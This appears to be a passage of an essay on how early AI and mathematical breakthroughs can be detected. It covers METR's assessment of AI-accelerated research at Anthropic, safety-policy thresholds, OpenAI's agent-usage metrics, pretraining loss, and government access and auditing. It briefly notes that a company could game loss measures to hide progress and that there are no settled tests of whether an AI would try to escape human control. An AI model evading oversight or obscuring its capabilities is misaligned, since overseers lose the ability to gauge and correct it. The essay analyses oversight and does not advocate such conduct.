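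Neural ODEs won a best-paper award at NeurIPS in 2018. A network with residual connections changes its numbers, h, by a separate correction at each layer. A neural ODE replaces the layers with a smooth change over time,

dh/dt = f(h, t)

and a standard equation solver decides how many steps to take. Solvers can need a lot of steps, which makes the networks slow, and they never displaced ordinary layers. They found a use with data recorded at irregular times, such as medical records. A descendant of the idea also reached commercial products, because image generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 turn random noise into a picture by following an equation of this kind.

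State-space models came closest to replacing the transformer. Like an LSTM, they keep a fixed-size summary of the text read so far, but a chip can process the whole text in parallel during training. The computation they need grows in proportion to the text's length, while attention's grows with the square of the length. Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced a version called Mamba in December 2023 and reported that it matched transformers twice its size.

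Six months later, researchers at Nvidia compared the designs at 8 billion parameters. Pure state-space models matched the transformer on many tasks but did worse when they had to copy something from earlier in the text, such as a number from a phone book. A hybrid that kept a few attention layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by 2.65 points on average. IBM and Nvidia have since released such hybrids, so by 2026 Mamba had become a useful component.

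In 2022, the AI researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush bet against each other on whether transformer-like models would still lead most language benchmarks on January 1, 2027. Frankle bet that they would, and with a few weeks to go, he looks likely to win.

All three designs had the signs a watcher would look for: respected authors and strong results on small problems. Someone watching for a replacement for the transformer would count all three as false alarms, but two turned out to be useful, so someone watching for any valuable new method might count only one.

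Settling the matter took a lot of compute. Each of the longest training runs in Nvidia's comparison took about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOPs, estimated by the usual rule of six FLOPs per parameter for each word fragment of training data. That is over 4,000 times Barnett's estimate for all the experiments in the transformer paper.

### Attempts to predict which research will matter

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, tried to automate the search for emerging technologies. Its FUSE programme, which began in the early 2010s, paid several teams to build systems that would pick them out from scientific papers and patents. Kathleen McKeown's team at Columbia University used technical terms to represent scientific concepts and predicted each concept's later impact. In experiments on 3.8 million full papers and 48 million shorter records, the text of the papers was significantly more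 useful for prediction than data such as authors and citations, and combining the two worked best.

That result shows which evidence helps predict a concept's impact, but it doesn't give a hit rate for breakthroughs. The approach also works only for ideas that already have a name in use. In 1960 the doubling step behind the fast Fourier transform had no common name, so such a system would have had nothing to count.

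Papers that lie neglected for decades are an even harder target. Qing Ke and three colleagues looked for them among 22 million papers in a 2015 study. They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year, and measured how far the real figures fell below the line. If c(t) is the number of citations in year t, and L(t) is the height of the line, the score is

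B = sum, from the first year to the best year, of (L(t) − c(t)) ÷ max(1, c(t))

Suppose a paper gets one citation a year for ten years and then 11 in the next. A straight line from the first year's count to the last rises by one a year. The yearly gaps between that line and the actual counts are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, which add up to a B of 45. A paper whose citations rise by the same number each year has a B of zero.

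Ke's group found no clear boundary between neglected papers and ordinary ones. The B scores fall off smoothly, so a long delay in recognition is a normal part of science. But nobody can calculate a paper's B until after the year in which it is cited most. In its ninth year, the paper in the example looks exactly like one that will get a single citation a year forever.

Language models offer a more direct test, because they can read a proposal and predict whether it will work. Jiaxin Wen, Chenglei Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could predict which of two competing ideas from AI papers had scored better on a set of benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas and tested it on 1,585 pairs from papers published after the model's training data ended. It picked the winner 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the language-processing pairs that they also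 gave to 25 experts, the system scored 64.4% and the experts 48.9%. The system scored 63.6% on unpublished ideas.

Untrained models did no better than chance, so the skill came from studying thousands of past results. It would be useful for choosing between two experiments. Finding a breakthrough is much harder because only one in 2,000 candidates in the invented example is a breakthrough, whereas half the candidates in the pairs are winners. A signal that correctly classified 77% of breakthroughs and 77% of duds would catch about 4 of the 5 breakthroughs and raise about 2,300 false alarms, nearly 600 for each breakthrough caught.

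### What METR could see inside Anthropic

All of these attempts relied on published work, but in 2026 an outside group, METR, studied Anthropic from the inside. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees there from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

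METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. The main public evidence is that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

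Someone who followed only released models could have missed this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone are also consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The unreleased models rule out that explanation. METR dated each of these models by the day most employees could use it, as Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

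The public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an estimate of speed but much less information about causes. According to the assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind the conclusions, saying that it could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, where an important new training method would most likely show up. METR may therefore have seen signs of such a method that the public could not see.

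A capability index can't show why progress speeds up. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, reports that the company attributed the curve's first upward bend to advances by human researchers. The notes also describe the slope as backward-looking, because it reflects the work that went into a model, not what the model will contribute to the next one.

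The assessment came out a week after the fieldwork ended, but about thirteen months after the faster pace began. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the subject closely, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

METR also depended on Anthropic for access. It takes no payment from AI companies and is funded by donations, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But Anthropic decided what METR could see and publish. Partway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticized redactions.

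### A threshold that is hard to locate

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company observes or expects the speedup. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company said that AI had sped up progress significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the confidential version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it still considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

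METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. On November 10, 118 days after July 15, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

The delay is not surprising, because METR estimates that the speedup could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. With a range that wide, no one can say in which month the speedup passed 2. The company can also move the date by choosing how cautious to be, because its policy lets it act on expectations.

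Staff surveys do little to narrow the range. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and concluded that the report's employee survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what question produced the fourfold figure and how long people spent answering it.

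The threshold can detect a speedup from any source, including thousands of small improvements that nobody would call a breakthrough, but not a new idea that hasn't yet made anything faster.

### OpenAI's measures of its own research

OpenAI has published more about its daily work. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much its researchers use AI agents and how often the agents succeed. By mid-August the research organization was getting 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every human workday, up from less than one before June. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth of users more than $7,000.

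OpenAI acknowledges that these numbers have limits. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but available compute had also grown. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also expects work that is hard to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the bottleneck.

These figures measure effort, so they could rise months before results do and might give early warning that research in general is speeding up. They would probably not reveal a particular discovery, because a researcher with an excellent idea might use no more agents than a colleague with a bad one, and high-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

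How a company divides its compute might be more revealing, because managers who think they have found something important will give it more chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring compute allocation, along with the share of research that AI performs and how well people oversee its actions. But allocation also shifts for other reasons. In the week after OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model in August, the model's share of the chips it had been using for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, and other models took up about 85% of what it lost. An outsider who saw only that shift might have concluded that OpenAI had found a better design.

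### Pretraining loss as an early gauge

In November and December 2026, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic each published their company's record of pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026) says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Staff can therefore learn of a better design before the model finishes training, and long before customers use it.

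Pretraining loss does not capture gains from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a later reasoning model. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. If those scores are on Epoch AI's index, where the best models were then gaining about 15 points a year, someone watching only the loss would have missed about a year and a half of progress.

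Comparing companies is harder still. Cotra and Denain note that OpenAI measured its models on text from its own codebase, so no rival can run the same test. A company could also manipulate the measure to make its progress look slow. Larsen, Lifland and Westover point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that one could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, and it would be bad at predicting ordinary text.

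Indexes compiled outside the labs reflect gains from every stage of training, but only after a model is released, and they are a poor guide to when a change began. The 2024 acceleration began in April according to Epoch AI's index, before o1 was released, but in October according to METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, just after the release.

### Government access and outside auditors

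An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, describes the result as a licensing system in practice. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, which became available again on July 1. The Information reported in November that the administration would not release details of the framework.

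Thirty days' notice before release is useful for testing whether a finished model can help someone build a weapon, but it is little warning of a new method. If the rule had applied to o1, officials would have received the model in mid-August 2024, almost nine months after newspapers wrote about Q*. The company would not have had to explain how the model worked. If a company keeps a model for its own researchers, there is no release date to count back from.

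Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start before they have standards to apply. Auditors of internal controls check whether a company follows its procedures. They would learn of a new training method only if a procedure required someone to report it.

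Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an advanced AI would try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardized claims an auditor could verify. She wants companies to publish their evidence, rather than just have an auditor approve it privately, so that other researchers can examine it and work out what the standards should be.

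### What warning the historical cases gave

The table gives the best signal in each case and the longest lead time that someone could reasonably have had.

| Breakthrough | Best signal | Who could see it | Lead time | What could hide it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex method, 1947 | None until someone ran it on a large problem | Dantzig's group | None | A picture that made the method look slow |
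| Fast Fourier transform, 1965 | Rising demand for one slow calculation | Anyone with large transforms to run | About 5 years, if the signs were clear by 1960 | Equal demand for calculations that nobody could speed up |
| Public-key cryptography, 1976 | Ellis's proof that it was possible | GCHQ staff | 6 years for GCHQ, none for the public | Official secrecy |
| Fast interior methods, 1984 | Khachiyan's guarantee | Specialists | 5 years | The slowness of Khachiyan's own method |
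| Fermat's Last Theorem, 1994 | Ribet's theorem | Number theorists | 8 years | Belief that the remaining step was out of reach |
| Cap set bound, 2016 | A new argument for a similar problem | Readers of one short paper | 10 days | Attention to Fourier analysis |
| The transformer's advantage at scale, clear by GPT-3 in 2020 | A steeper loss curve | Any lab that trained both designs at several sizes | Almost 3 years, had anyone run the test in 2017 | Training settings that suited the older network |
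| o1, 2024 | Press reports about Q* | Anyone | Almost 10 months | Lack of detail |
| Riemann hypothesis, 2026 | AI's rapid gains in mathematics | Anyone | About 9 months for major AI proofs, none for this one | Expert forecasts that lagged behind the models |

The table lists only successes, so it makes the signals look more reliable than they were. It does suggest where extra warning could come from. GCHQ had years of notice because its staff knew about an unpublished result. Someone could have shown the transformer's advantage years earlier with a measurement that needed fairly few resources. With o1, outsiders had the right general idea but no way to check it.

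### Measurements that would add warning

Companies could report how much each important new method gains at several model sizes. Take two invented methods that both halve the compute needed at 10^21 FLOPs:

| Compute (FLOPs) | Gain from method A | Gain from method B |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 2 | 1 |
| 10^20 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 10^21 | 2 | 2 |
| 10^25, if the pattern continues | 2 | 8 |

Someone who saw only the results at 10^21 FLOPs would think the methods were equally good. The smaller runs show that B could matter far more. Large developers usually have such runs already, because they test ideas on small models before training an expensive one.

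Outsiders could also use this test as the second check on an alarm. In the study by Gundlach and colleagues, a full series of sizes for one design took about 96 chip-hours. Testing all 204 alarms in the invented example would take about 20,000 chip-hours, or about $50,000 at $2.50 an hour. Finding good settings for each design would add a much larger cost. The pattern may also not continue at larger sizes, and the test would miss a method that helps only in reinforcement learning unless someone designed a separate version for that stage.

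Confidential reporting would also cover methods that outsiders have never heard of. A company might have to tell a government office or an evaluator about any unpublished method that cuts compute at least threefold, or whose gain grows with scale. If OpenAI had been under such a rule at the time of the Q* reports, officials could have known that the method worked, and roughly how, about ten months before o1 was released.

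Companies would object that the office might leak, and even simple figures can help competitors. Pachocki writes that publishing OpenAI's loss measurements gives competitors a clearer view of where the company stands. The office might also prefer secrecy. After IBM discussed differential cryptanalysis with the NSA, the public didn't learn of the method for another 14 years or more. An official who regards a new training method as a national advantage has a similar reason to keep it secret.

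A reporting rule could also fail without anyone breaking it. If AI agents find hundreds of improvements of 1% each, none would reach the threshold, although 200 of them would multiply efficiency by more than seven if their gains all compounded. The rule would need a second trigger based on total efficiency. METR appears to have seen estimates of that kind at Anthropic, so the companies can produce them.

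*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a far more radical proposal from the AI Futures Project. Under an agreement between the United States and China, anyone could see the training code, scaling curves and designs that AI researchers see, and run the same experiments. No single office could then keep a discovery secret. But every developer would get access to a dangerous method on the same day, and the agreement would have to be in force before the breakthrough.

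Outside replication can expose exaggerated claims. Outsiders waited about five years for a proper test of Karmarkar's claimed 50-fold speedup. An evaluator with the code could have run one in weeks. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, which would leave them well placed to repeat experiments themselves.

Chip time for a small replication costs little, but skilled people are scarcer, and a small test can't settle what happens at large scale. Nvidia's comparison of Mamba with the transformer tested the designs at a useful size, but it came out six months after Mamba. If a takeoff lasted only months, a replication that took that long could finish after the decisions that depended on it.
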